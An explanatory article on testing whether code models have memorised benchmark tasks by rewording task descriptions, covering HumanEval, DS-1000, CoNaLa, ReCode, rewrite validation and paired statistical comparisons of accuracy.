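# Rewriting benchmark task descriptions to test whether a code model has memorised them

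## What the test is meant to detect

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to compare language models that write programs. Each task includes a plain-language description of what the code should do, called the intent, and a grader runs the model's code against a set of tests. The score should reflect programming skill. But if the same tasks were in the model's training data, a correct program may come from memorisation, meaning that the model recalls a particular training example instead of working out the answer from the description. One way to tell recall from skill is to rewrite the task, give the model both versions and compare the results. Researchers have done this with code models since at least 2022.

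### One task and its score

HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks that OpenAI released in 2021, is the benchmark that comes up most often in this literature. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) prints one of its shortest tasks as an example. The task opens with a function signature, `def incr_list(l: list):`, which names the function and its inputs. It is followed by a description, "Return list with elements incremented by 1", and two worked examples, one of which turns `[1, 2, 3]` into `[2, 3, 4]`. The model has to write the rest, and OpenAI's Codex model correctly produced `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. Every task also has a reference solution, the benchmark's own correct program, which for a function this small can hardly differ much from Codex's answer.

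The resemblance does not affect the grade. A four-line loop that builds the new list one number at a time also passes. Chen and colleagues graded by tests, 7.7 per task on average, because many different programs can do the same job. They also found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of single attempts that pass all of a task's tests. Chen and colleagues drew 200 attempts per task. If c of n attempts pass, the task's pass@1 is c/n, and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. Codex scored 28.8% overall, but its results varied widely between tasks. Its pass@1 was 90% on the list task and 0.5% on one that asked it to decode a scrambled string.

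### Contamination, seen from outside

Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval tasks by hand because Codex had trained on GitHub, the code-hosting site, which already held solutions to many published problems. The precaution did not work for long, because the tasks themselves spread on GitHub. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) searched the site for the task descriptions and found each at least 43 times, with a median of 99.

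A rewriting test is meant to detect contamination in the narrow sense, which is the presence of benchmark tasks, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Matton and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include picking the version of a model that happens to do best on HumanEval, which can inflate a score without any task entering the training data.

Someone who holds a model's training data can search it for test examples. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues did this with their own training corpus in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) and found around 10% of the examples from a set of translation tests. Outsiders rarely have that option, since most developers of leading models keep their training data private, and finding a task on GitHub proves only that it was available to collect. A failed search doesn't prove much either, because text matching tends to miss reworded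 copies, as *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) notes. Matton and colleagues point out that tasks can also reach the training data without leaving a public trace, because people who test a commercial model send it the benchmark's tasks, and the company may later turn a sample of that traffic into training data.

A model can train on a task and gain nothing from it, so a confirmed match doesn't show that the model's score benefited. *Data Contamination* (2022) therefore measures separately how well a model has memorised test examples and how much it exploits them to score better.

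Sometimes a model recites benchmark tasks it has memorised. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four base models (models without the further training that turns them into assistants) keep writing after they had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued through HumanEval in order. Over repeated runs it wrote out 96% of the tasks, none of which were in its input at the time, along with their reference solutions and, in one case, the original misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did this for 9%. Recitation on that scale is about as close to proof of training on the tasks as an outsider can get, but a model that recites nothing may still have trained on them.

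In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects that a model must fix. Every leading model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task text for at least some tasks. The company concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected whether and how often a model had trained on the tasks. Its second reason was that 59.4% of the 138 tasks its o3 model did not reliably solve had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of those tasks were broken too.

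### Text, link and solution

A model can memorise a task by remembering the text of its description, the link from that description to its solution, or the solution alone. Rewording the description affects these kinds of memorisation to different degrees.

One sign that a model has memorised a task description is that it can complete the description from its opening. Matton and colleagues gave an unnamed commercial system the start of a HumanEval task about "happy" strings, stopping mid-word before the definition. The system supplied the missing definition, that a happy string has at least three letters and any three in a row are all different, which would be very hard to guess. On another task, the same system left out the condition that only letters in even positions count, so such memory can be incomplete. Remembering a description also does not by itself enable a model to pass the tests,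 because the description does not contain the solution.

A model can remember only the solution to a task, even if the benchmark's description was never in its training data. The fixes that SWE-bench Verified asks for are in later versions of the same public projects. In one task from Django, a web framework, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on the task included a remark that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI traced this to knowledge of Django's release notes, which any model trained on public software documentation could have learned.

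Exposure to a benchmark raises a model's score most directly when the model learns to link a task's wording to its solution, so that it reproduces the program when given those words. Researchers who study language data have long suspected that the harm comes from seeing questions and answers together. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) looked separately for test questions on their own and for questions with their answers attached, and *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) ranked exposure to the answers as the most harmful kind.

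Kocyigit and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment, though on translation rather than code. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on a corpus cleared of the test sentences, then made further versions by adding back only the originals, only the translations, or both as pairs. Adding the pairs consistently raised scores, by up to 30 BLEU points in the larger model and about 9 in the smaller. Adding only the originals or only the translations had small, inconsistent effects, and any gains were about the same on a fresh test set, which suggests that they did not distort the measurement.

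One result makes the link harder to isolate. When Kocyigit and colleagues inserted both halves of each pair at separate points in training, scores rose more than with the translations alone but less than with the halves kept together. The models had apparently connected some of the halves themselves, and the larger model benefited more. If code models can do the same, and there is no obvious reason why they couldn't, a capable one may connect a description to a program that appeared elsewhere in its training data.

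A paraphrase changes the wording of the intent but not the correct program. The list task might become "Add one to every number in the list and give back the new list". If the old words triggered the stored program, the new ones may not, and the model then has to work out the answer. Rewording can therefore detect a memorised link between description and program, to the extent that the link depends on particular words. It is much less effective at detecting a stored solution, because the old program is still correct and a model that understands the new description well enough to identify that program can still use it. Asking a model to complete a description tests its memory of the text more directly than asking it for code.

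### The inference and its premise

*DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of data-science tasks drawn from the programming forum Stack Overflow, explains the reasoning behind the test. If a model "truly knows how to solve those problems", it should also solve similar ones of the same difficulty. By this logic, if a model does worse on the rewritten tasks, part of its original score must have come from recall.

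One study changed the descriptions of 20 exercises from numpy-100, a collection whose solutions people have copied several thousand times on GitHub. The changes, such as turning "Create a 5x5 matrix" into "I need a matrix sized 5x5", did not affect the solutions. A version of Codex had a pass@1 of 72.5% on the original descriptions and 50.8% on the changed ones. That is a large drop for such small changes, even considering that each exercise accounts for five percentage points.

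The argument works only if the rewrite is no harder than the original. Lai and colleagues say that the difficulty stays the same for humans, which is plausible, but the inference is about models. Treating the whole drop in a model's accuracy as evidence of recall assumes that a model that had never seen the original would lose no accuracy on the rewrite.

Suppose a developer trained the same model twice, once with the benchmark in the training data and once without it.

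| | Original intents | Reworded intents | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the benchmark | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Trained without it | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

Rewriting alone lowers the score by 5 points, so exposure accounts for 10 of the 15 points that the first model loses. But exposure had raised that model's original score by 20 points, from 60% to 80%, and half of that advantage remains after rewriting (65% against 55%). Even when perfectly corrected for the effect of rewriting, the drop measures only the part of the benefit that new wording removes. For a commercial model, the scores without exposure, in the second row of the table, are nearly always unavailable.

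Changing the wording of a task can probably change a model's score even when the model has not memorised the task. *CodeInsight* (Beau and Crabbé, 2024) evaluated three open models on the same Python tasks and tests with slightly different instructions. Adding "Return the Result." to the end of each intent raised Mistral 7B from 4.7% to 10.1% and CodeLlama 13B from 44.7% to 48.1%. Adding an opening sentence that described the model as a powerful code generator lowered CodeLlama to 40.3%. Mistral improved because, in about a quarter of cases, it had been printing its result when the tests expected the function to return it. These changes added instructions rather than paraphrasing the tasks, but they moved scores by several points with no sign that memorisation was involved.

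### CoNaLa and the "rewritten intent"

The word "intent" is familiar in this field from CoNaLa, a set of Stack Overflow questions paired with short Python snippets. *Learning to Mine Aligned Code and Natural Language Pairs from Stack Overflow* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an English description of what the person asking wants to do, usually part of the question's title. The dataset also has a field called "rewritten intent", which, despite its name, is not an early version of the memorisation test.

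Yin and colleagues had annotators reword CoNaLa's intents to match the code more closely, not to test for memorisation. The annotators made as few changes as possible and mentioned the variables that the snippet used. The rewritten versions were meant for later applications that might need tighter pairs of text and code, and Yin and colleagues did not use them in their own experiments. On the CoNaLa site, Carnegie Mellon University gives the example "How do I check if all elements in a list are the same?", which became "check if all elements in list mylist are the same". The snippet is `len(set(mylist)) == 1`. The original question doesn't give the list's name, which mattered because the CoNaLa challenge scored answers by their textual overlap with the snippet.

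In the copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, the question "empty a list" appears twice, once rewritten with a list called `lst` and once with `alist`, and the two snippets differ only in that name. Beau and Crabbé (2022) also used the names to reduce the number of words their model had to learn. In *The impact of lexical and grammatical processing on generating code*, they replaced the names with stock labels such as `var_0` and `lst_0` in both the description and the code, then restored the real names afterwards.

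A model that does better on CoNaLa's rewritten intents than on the original questions may be using the extra information in the rewrites, so the comparison is weak evidence about memorisation.

Concern about memorisation came later, with Beau and Crabbé's CodeInsight dataset. Their annotators reworded CoNaLa's task descriptions, turned the snippets into functions with standard argument names and wrote tests for them, partly to stop models from repeating solutions they had seen in training. On 812 of these examples, GPT-4's BLEU score fell from 58.8 before the changes to 47.6 after. Beau and Crabbé took the fall as a sign that the reworking had made a difference, but still credited GPT-4 with real coding ability because it passed 64% of the new tests. The fall is hard to interpret because the annotators also changed the reference code, which BLEU compares with the model's output. Pass rates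 would have been a better guide, but CoNaLa had no tests, so there is no earlier pass rate to compare with the 64%.

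## How the rewritten descriptions are made and checked

Researchers who rewrite a benchmark to test for memorisation follow roughly the same steps. They choose the tasks, decide what to change and write the new descriptions. They update the function signatures, worked examples, tests and reference solutions to match. Then they check the result and run the model on both versions under the same settings. A mistake at any step can change the model's score, and researchers can't tell from the score alone that a mistake was the cause.

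### Choosing the tasks and the change

The original tasks need checking for bugs before they are rewritten. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reworded 427 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and found that six had bugs in the function or the tests. If a rewriter fixes such a bug only in the new version, that version is fairer than the original and the two scores are no longer comparable.

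The age of the tasks also matters, because a model is more likely to have trained on older ones. *Beyond Retrieval* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses 342 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming-contest problems. About half came from contests between September 2024 and January 2025, and the rest from January to April 2025. If a model's training data ends before the newer batch, the accuracy it loses when those problems are rewritten gives an estimate of how much rewriting lowers accuracy on tasks the model has never seen.

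The main kinds of rewrite differ in what they do to the correct program.

| Rewrite | What changes | Effect on the correct program | Does the old solution still pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The wording of the description | None | Yes |
| New examples or code context | The worked examples, or the code around the part the model writes | Same logic, sometimes in a different wrapper | Usually |
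| Consistent renaming | Each chosen identifier, everywhere it appears | Same logic under new names | Only after the same renaming |
| Changed requirement | Something the task asks for | Different | No |
| Deliberately harder version | Extra conditions or steps | Different, often longer | No |

Lai and colleagues divide the rewrites in DS-1000 in much the same way. Rewrites that make a task harder help keep a benchmark difficult but are a poor test of memory, because a model that never saw the original would also lose accuracy on them. Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to produce several kinds of rewrite from HumanEval. One original task is to count the vowels in a string. A subtle variant counts only lowercase vowels, and a harder one adds a custom list of vowels. A model that repeats the old program fails both,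 but failure on the harder one could just as easily come from the extra work.

Published rewrites often combine several kinds of change. Xue and colleagues instructed a model to replace the names of people and companies, move the problem to a new setting, substitute objects and synonyms, and rename variables and functions. In one example, a problem about calculating profit from stock trades becomes one about working out score changes in a game tournament. *DyCodeEval* (2025) also changes the setting and keeps the logic, using several cooperating AI agents. Making several changes at once leaves fewer details that the model could have memorised, but if accuracy falls, the result doesn't show which change was responsible.

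### One task, rewritten three ways

In an invented example, a task gives the model a list of scores, and every version of the description also states that the list has at least two different values.

| Version | Description | Correct code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Return the second-highest value in `scores`, counting equal values once. | `def pick_second(scores): return sorted(set(scores))[-2]` | `pick_second([60, 90, 90, 80, 70]) == 80` |
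| Paraphrase | Find the value in `scores` that comes just below the largest. A value that appears several times counts as one. | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Consistent renaming | Return the second-highest value in `points`, counting equal values once. | `def get_second(points): return sorted(set(points))[-2]` | `get_second([60, 90, 90, 80, 70]) == 80` |
| Changed requirement | Return the second-lowest value in `scores`, counting equal values once. | `def pick_second(scores): return sorted(set(scores))[1]` | `pick_second([60, 90, 90, 80, 70]) == 70` |

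The new name `get_second` gives the same hint as `pick_second`. A meaningless name such as `f7` would remove that hint, which might make the task harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

The changed requirement differs from the original by one word. If a model reproduces the old program, that program returns 80 and fails the test, provided the correct answer for the test list isn't also 80. The list `[70, 90, 90, 80]` has only three different values, so 80 is both the second-highest and the second-lowest, and the old program would pass.

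### How a careless rewrite misleads

If the paraphrase were "Find the second value from the top of `scores`", with no rule about repeats, 90 would be a reasonable answer for the test list, but a model that gave it would fail. A model that memorised the original might still ignore repeats and pass. The test is meant to detect memorisation, but the missing rule would penalise a model that was not trained on the task.

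An old name left in a test has a similar effect. If the description asks for `get_second` but the test still calls `pick_second`, a correct program fails because the grader can't find the function. The old name is now required but doesn't appear in the description. A model that remembers the old name can pass by using it instead of the one in the description.

A rewrite can also give away the method, as in "Remove the repeats from `scores`, sort the rest in ascending order and return the second value from the end." A model that solved the original task from memory can follow these steps instead, so its score doesn't fall and the memorisation goes unnoticed.

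Rewrites meant to preserve a description's meaning can still change how much help the model gets, so the task may become easier or harder even though the correct program stays the same. Xia and colleagues had GPT-4 reword all 164 HumanEval descriptions twice, once at greater length and once more concisely. The longer versions can include extra hints and explanations of the examples, and the shorter ones can leave out simple examples.

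### Rewriting by hand or with a model

Rewriting by hand is slow. Even changing a request for a minimum into one for a maximum required Lai and colleagues' annotators to find every "min", "smallest" and "minimum" in the description, then update the surrounding code, the reference solution and the grader. At least three people who knew the relevant software library reviewed each finished problem.

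A language model can draft the rewrites far more cheaply. In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to rewrite MBPP+, a version of MBPP with 378 tasks, and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 harder tasks. They put the cost of one round, with three kinds of rewrite for both benchmarks, at about $450, or roughly ten cents per rewrite.

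Xia and colleagues found that GPT-4's first drafts could contain contradictory sentences or wrong examples, so they set up a repair loop. GPT-4 solved the new task, and they ran its solution on a set of test inputs to get the expected outputs. GPT-4 then used these outputs to add or correct the examples in the description, and solved the task again from the revised text. If the two solutions gave different outputs, GPT-4 rephrased the description and the process started over. Xia and colleagues also checked every finished problem themselves, which is important because two solutions from the same model can rest on the same misreading of the task.

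In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had one model reword a set of SWE-bench Verified issues and a verifier model check each rewrite for missing or weakened conditions. If the verifier found any, the text went back for repair. An engineer reviewed the final version. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 both to write the rewrites and to judge them. A model may well overlook an ambiguity it introduced, so their human review is stronger evidence than GPT-5's approval.

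### Checking the tests, the text and the difficulty

The easiest check is to run code. For a paraphrase, programs that passed the original tests should still pass after the rewrite, and Xue and colleagues reran the full test suite to confirm this. They had told the rewriting model to leave purely numerical tests alone and to change others only as much as necessary, so a test listing books might list tools instead and expect the same count. For a changed requirement, the new reference solution should pass the new tests and the old one should fail them. For this reason, Lai and colleagues required their graders to reject the old solutions. This check would have caught the bad test in the `[70, 90, 90, 80]` example above.

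Running the reference solution against the tests can't show whether a rewritten description is accurate, because the description isn't used in the run. The careless paraphrase that lost the rule about repeats would pass this check, since neither the program nor the test had changed. The check can also be circular. For MBPP+, Zhang and colleagues kept the official test inputs and generated the expected outputs by running the new reference solution. That solution will therefore pass its own tests even if it doesn't do what the description asks.

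So people have to read the rewrites. Four experienced Python programmers reviewed all of Zhang and colleagues' rewritten tasks, checking that each description matched its solution and that the task was about as difficult as the original. They didn't see any model's answers or scores, which matters because a reviewer who knows that a model failed a task may look harder for faults in it. They initially accepted 97.6% of the MBPP+ rewrites and 94.9% of the BigCodeBench rewrites, and the rejected ones were regenerated.

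| Difficulty compared with the original | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 5% | 10% |
| Similar | 91% | 79% |
| Harder | 4% | 11% |

The harder and easier rewrites nearly cancel out, so they should have little effect on an average over the whole benchmark. Results on single tasks are less reliable, because about one in five BigCodeBench rewrites was noticeably easier or harder than its original. These are also human judgements of difficulty, which may not match how difficult the tasks are for a model.

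GPT-5 wrote all of the new descriptions and none of the originals, a difference that reviewers can't remove, so a change in accuracy could come from the change of author. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to reword the originals without changing what they required, then tested six models from Alibaba's open Qwen family on the result. On MBPP+, all six did slightly better with GPT-5's wording. On BigCodeBench, the five models that solved enough of the original tasks to compare lost an average of about 5% of their original score, and the largest drop was from 38.0% to 34.7%. Scores fell far more on both benchmarks when the requirement changed, so GPT-5's style alone is unlikely to explain those losses.

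The control doesn't fully isolate the effect of the author, because a paraphrase can also disrupt recall. The small loss on BigCodeBench could come from GPT-5's writing style, the loss of some memorised wording, or both. The result on MBPP+ is easier to interpret because there was no loss.

### Running both versions

Researchers should give the model both versions with the same instructions, tools and time limits, and sample its answers in the same way. When Lai and colleagues tested Codex on numpy-100, they sampled ten attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.7, which allows some randomness in the model's choice of words. This randomness means the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even when its description hasn't changed. Researchers can run the original version twice to see how large those differences are.

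The model that wrote the rewrites should not be the only one tested on them, because models tend to do better on material they produced. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this for seven models on mathematics and language-understanding questions. They divided each model's score by the group's average, then compared this ratio on a benchmark the model had generated with the ratio on one people had written. On average, the ratio was 0.103 higher on models' own mathematics questions and 0.058 higher on their own language questions.

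Yuan and colleagues also tested the possible causes of a model's advantage separately. When the model only paraphrased human-written questions, its advantage was about 0.02 in mathematics and 0.006 in language understanding. When it supplied the answer key for those questions, the advantage was 0.092 and 0.055. A model tends to repeat its own mistakes, and these are marked correct if the answer key contains them too.

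If these results carry over to code, the risk depends on the kind of rewrite. A paraphrase keeps the benchmark's own tests, so a model tested on its own paraphrases should have only a small advantage. Even a small advantage could offset part of the accuracy the model loses when familiar wording disappears, and make it appear to rely less on memorisation than it does. A changed requirement needs a new reference solution and new expected outputs. If the same model writes those and is then tested against them, it can misinterpret the task in the same way both times and still pass.

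When a model writes a benchmark, also using it as the judge increases its bias towards itself. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation from languages such as Bemba and Aymara, then score the translations. Averaged over four languages, each model ranked its own translations first. The bias was smaller when the models only wrote the texts and an independent metric scored the translations. Code benchmarks avoid the worst of this bias because tests decide whether a program is correct.

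Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 to rewrite the descriptions and tested Qwen and Llama models on them, so no model was tested on its own rewrites. Xue and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to rewrite the descriptions and tested Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### ReCode and the test of robustness

Automatic rewriting of code tasks began as a way to test how well code models cope with the small variations found in real use, such as typing errors and different naming styles, rather than to detect memorisation. For this purpose, *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied more than 30 automatic changes to HumanEval and MBPP tasks, covering the description, the function name, and the syntax and layout of any code already supplied.

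Ten of the changes apply to the description. One translates it into German and back, which usually gives a good paraphrase. Others introduce typos, random capitals, extra spaces or a different tense. To avoid damaging the code, Wang and colleagues used a parser to find the function, variable and type names in each task and protected them from these changes. When they changed a function name on purpose, they also changed it wherever else the prompt mentioned it.

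Ordinary words were not protected in this way. One MBPP task is to find all words in a string that are at least four characters long. Automatic synonym replacement changed this to words "which equal at least 4 character long in a chain". Five annotators compared 150 changed tasks with their originals, and a majority judged the meaning to be exactly the same for 90% of them. That is good for an automatic method, but any real changes of meaning in the remaining 10% could by themselves lower a model's score.

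Wang and colleagues scored the models by their worst case. For each type of change, they made five altered versions of every task, and a model got credit only if it solved all five. A model with an independent 90% chance of solving each version would get credit only 59% of the time, even if it had memorised nothing.

The largest CodeGen model in the study, an open model with 16 billion parameters, solved 30.5% of the original HumanEval tasks, but only 12.8% under every version of all ten changes to the description. Wang and colleagues also counted tasks whose result changed in either direction, and these made up 35% of the benchmark. Those figures imply that roughly as many tasks went from fail to pass under at least one altered version as went from pass to fail. Lost recall would explain only the passes that became failures, so the drop from 30.5% to 12.8% is not a reliable measure of the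 share of tasks the model had memorised.

A memorisation test has to distinguish failures that occur because the model can no longer recall a solution from failures that occur because the new wording is harder. It therefore needs changes that add as little difficulty as possible, and an average over the rewritten versions suits it better than the worst result. A robustness test can count any failure on an altered task against the model, because the user gets a wrong program whatever the reason. Typing errors are a poor choice for a memorisation test because they can confuse a model that never saw the task and still leave most of the sentence recognisable to a model that has seen it.

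A model can fail on a clear, accurate paraphrase for reasons other than memorisation. One MBPP task asks for a function to "determine whether all the numbers are different from each other are not", which is awkward and contains a mistake. InCoder, an open model with 6 billion parameters, solved it. Translation into German and back produced a clearer description, "see if all numbers differ from each other", but InCoder then wrote a function that returned true when the list contained repeats. It may have memorised the original wording, or it may just have been unreliable on this task. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how often a similar model that had not been trained on MBPP makes the same mistake.

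## Comparing accuracy when only the wording changes

Researchers often report drops of only a few points after rewording a benchmark, and on a benchmark as small as HumanEval, chance alone can move a score that far. Interpreting a drop therefore requires an estimate of its uncertainty.

### Pairing each task with its rewrite

The change in pass@1 is the mean, over all tasks, of the pass rate on the paraphrase minus the pass rate on the original description. If a model passes 7 of 10 attempts on the original and 5 of 10 on the paraphrase, the difference for that task is −0.2.

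That mean equals the gap between the two overall scores, so pairing doesn't change the estimate. It does reduce the uncertainty, because some tasks are far harder than others and subtracting task by task removes that variation. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the mean, is s/√n, where n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of their differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of pairing for comparing two models on the same questions, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula. The method works equally well for comparing one model's results on two versions of a benchmark.

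Averaging several attempts per task reduces the uncertainty further, because the result of any single attempt depends partly on chance. For a benchmark with 164 tasks, the size of HumanEval, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the paired standard error at about 4 percentage points with one attempt per task and 1 to 2 points after averaging several.

A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the mean difference. For HumanEval, the researcher draws 164 tasks at random from the benchmark's 164, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean difference. The researcher repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each task drawn must include all its attempts and paraphrases, because ten attempts at one task are much less informative than single attempts at ten tasks. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples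 repeated attempts in this way, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with paraphrases of one question.

A sign test is a useful check alongside the interval. It counts gains and losses among the tasks whose results changed, regardless of the size of each change. If rewording makes no difference on balance, a changed task is equally likely to be a gain or a loss.

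In an invented example, a model makes one attempt at each version of 164 tasks.

| | Passes the paraphrase | Fails the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the original | 108 | 12 |
| Fails the original | 4 | 40 |

After the rewording, the model fails 12 tasks it had passed and passes 4 it had failed. Its score falls from 120 passes (73.2%) to 112 (68.3%), a drop of 4.9 points. Sixteen fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.08. The paired standard error of the drop is 2.4 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks would give a standard error of 5.0 points.

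The bootstrap interval for this example runs from a loss of nearly 10 points to almost exactly zero. A rough interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate just excludes zero, but the sign test is not significant at the usual 5% level. When the conclusion depends on the method, the evidence is borderline, and the researcher should have chosen the method before seeing the data. The same proportions on a benchmark twice the size would give a p-value of 0.007.

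Differences in accuracy should also keep their plus or minus signs. Zhang and colleagues report a relative drop for each model that counts any improvement as zero. Chance gains then can't offset chance losses, so averaging these figures tends to overstate the drop.

### Showing that two scores are equal

A p-value of 0.08 does not show that the paraphrases left accuracy unchanged. The interval in the example includes a loss of 9 points, which would matter to anyone using the benchmark. With few enough tasks, even a large drop will not be statistically significant. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about compressed models that developers call nearly as good as the originals, and recommends an equivalence test instead.

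Before running an equivalence test, the researcher fixes a margin, which is the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one against a loss larger than the margin and one against a gain larger than it. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) explains that, in practice, the whole 90% confidence interval for the paired difference has to lie within the margin.

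In the invented example, the 90% interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a loss of about 1, so the scores are equivalent within 10 points but not within 5. If the model had instead lost 8 tasks and gained 8, its score would be the same on both versions, but 164 tasks would only be enough to show equivalence to within about 4 points. Showing it to within 2 points would take about 660 tasks with the same rate of changed results.

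A difference can also be real but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found detectable differences between the two languages for four models. All were at most 4.8 points, well within the 10-point margin it used to define an unimportant difference. That margin would be too generous for a memorisation test, because most of the drops in the studies below are smaller than 10 points.

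### numpy-100 and DS-1000

Lai and colleagues reported some of the largest drops in accuracy in this literature. In their numpy-100 experiment, they tested Codex-002 on 20 problems. They then compared original and rewritten problems within DS-1000.

| Problems | Rewrite | Original | Rewritten | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| numpy-100 | Surface change | 72.5% | 50.8% | 21.7 points |
| numpy-100 | Changed requirement | 72.5% | 23.6% | 48.9 points |
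| DS-1000 | Surface change | 53.2% | 49.8% | 3.4 points |
| DS-1000 | Changed requirement | 47.2% | 38.2% | 9.0 points |

The original scores for DS-1000 differ between rows because the annotators rewrote different problems in each way.

On numpy-100, Codex-002 still gave the old answer in 36% of the cases where a requirement had changed, which made up nearly half of its failures on those cases. Lai and colleagues took this as a sign that it had memorised the solutions. That is probably right for many of the cases, but their example shows that a model can also reach the old answer by mistake. The original problem asks for the position of the 100th element in an array, and the solution contains the number 99 because Python counts from zero. The rewrite asks for the 99th element, so the correct number is 98. A model that fails to subtract one writes 99 and reproduces the old solution without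 having memorised it.

Some of the surface changes left the description alone and altered the code around the gap the model had to fill, for instance so that it completed a function instead of a few loose lines. Lai and colleagues report one score for these changes and the rewordings together, so it is unclear how much of the 21.7-point drop came from paraphrasing.

The sample of 20 problems is also very small. Ten attempts at each give 200 results, but the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of problems. Lai and colleagues report only averages, so this uncertainty has to be estimated. If the changes on individual problems had a standard deviation of 40 points, which is plausible when many problems go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong, the 95% interval would extend about 19 points either side of the estimate. The true surface drop could be anywhere from about 3 points to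 about 40. The drop after changing the requirement is too large to dismiss as an effect of the small sample.

Lai and colleagues explain the smaller drops on DS-1000 by how often the solutions appear online. The numpy-100 solutions have spread much more widely than the typical Stack Overflow answer. This is reasonable, since repetition in the training data should make a solution easier to recall. But they did not count copies of individual problems or check whether the most copied ones lost the most accuracy. The two sets also differ in other ways that could produce the same result.

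The numpy-100 and DS-1000 problems differ in length. A numpy-100 problem is a single sentence, so a paraphrase replaces nearly all the text the model is given. DS-1000 problems average 140 words and often include examples and code, much of which a paraphrase leaves in place. The DS-1000 "originals" also differed from the Stack Overflow posts that Codex-002 might have seen, because the annotators had already edited the posts to make them precise and testable. Those edits may have removed some of the recall that depends on exact wording before the comparison began.

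The 3.4-point drop is also uneven across libraries. Accuracy fell by 14.8 points on the 27 reworded problems for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but rose by 3.1 on the 57 for another library, Scikit-learn. Over the 125 problems outside PyTorch, the average drop is 0.8 points. Codex-002 may have memorised more PyTorch answers, or the PyTorch rewrites may have been harder, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

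### Later paraphrase results

Most later studies that changed only the wording found small effects. When Zhang and colleagues reworded MBPP+ tasks as a control, scores did not fall. Chen and colleagues reworded SWE-bench Verified issues and found that the scores of three models changed by 0, 0 and −2.0 points.

Outside code, *EngTrace* (2025) tested paraphrases of engineering problems. Domain experts kept 275 pairs and rejected another 39 that had passed every automatic check, mostly because the rewrite had dropped or altered a condition. No model's accuracy changed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. *EngTrace* also ran four models three more times on 300 problems to see how much their scores varied by chance. For two of the models, the change after paraphrasing was larger than this variation, so paraphrasing may still have a small effect.

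Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind ReCode, report an exception in *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each HumanEval description, then sampled ten programs per paraphrase from five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell from 68.0% to 60.1% for DeepSeek's model and by between 1.5 and 3.4 points for the other four.

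With that many samples, random variation in the model's answers is unlikely to explain an average drop of nearly 8 points. The same study's measure of instability is less convincing. It is the average size of the change in pass rate for each altered description, whether up or down, and it comes to 16.7 points for DeepSeek's model on the paraphrases. But if a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the pass rates from two sets of ten attempts at the same description will differ by about 18 points on average. Without a repeat run on the original descriptions, there is no way to know how much of the 16.7 points comes from the paraphrases.

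Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o revise the descriptions to fit the function signatures and examples more accurately. CodeLlama's score rose from 22.0% to 41.7%, while the other four models scored lower than they had on the original descriptions. It is therefore risky to assume that rewriting lowers every model's score by the same amount.

### When changed prompts raise correctness

In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 3,651 altered task descriptions. They took the 164 HumanEval tasks and 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, and used GPT-5 mini to write three altered versions of nearly every description, each changed in a different way.

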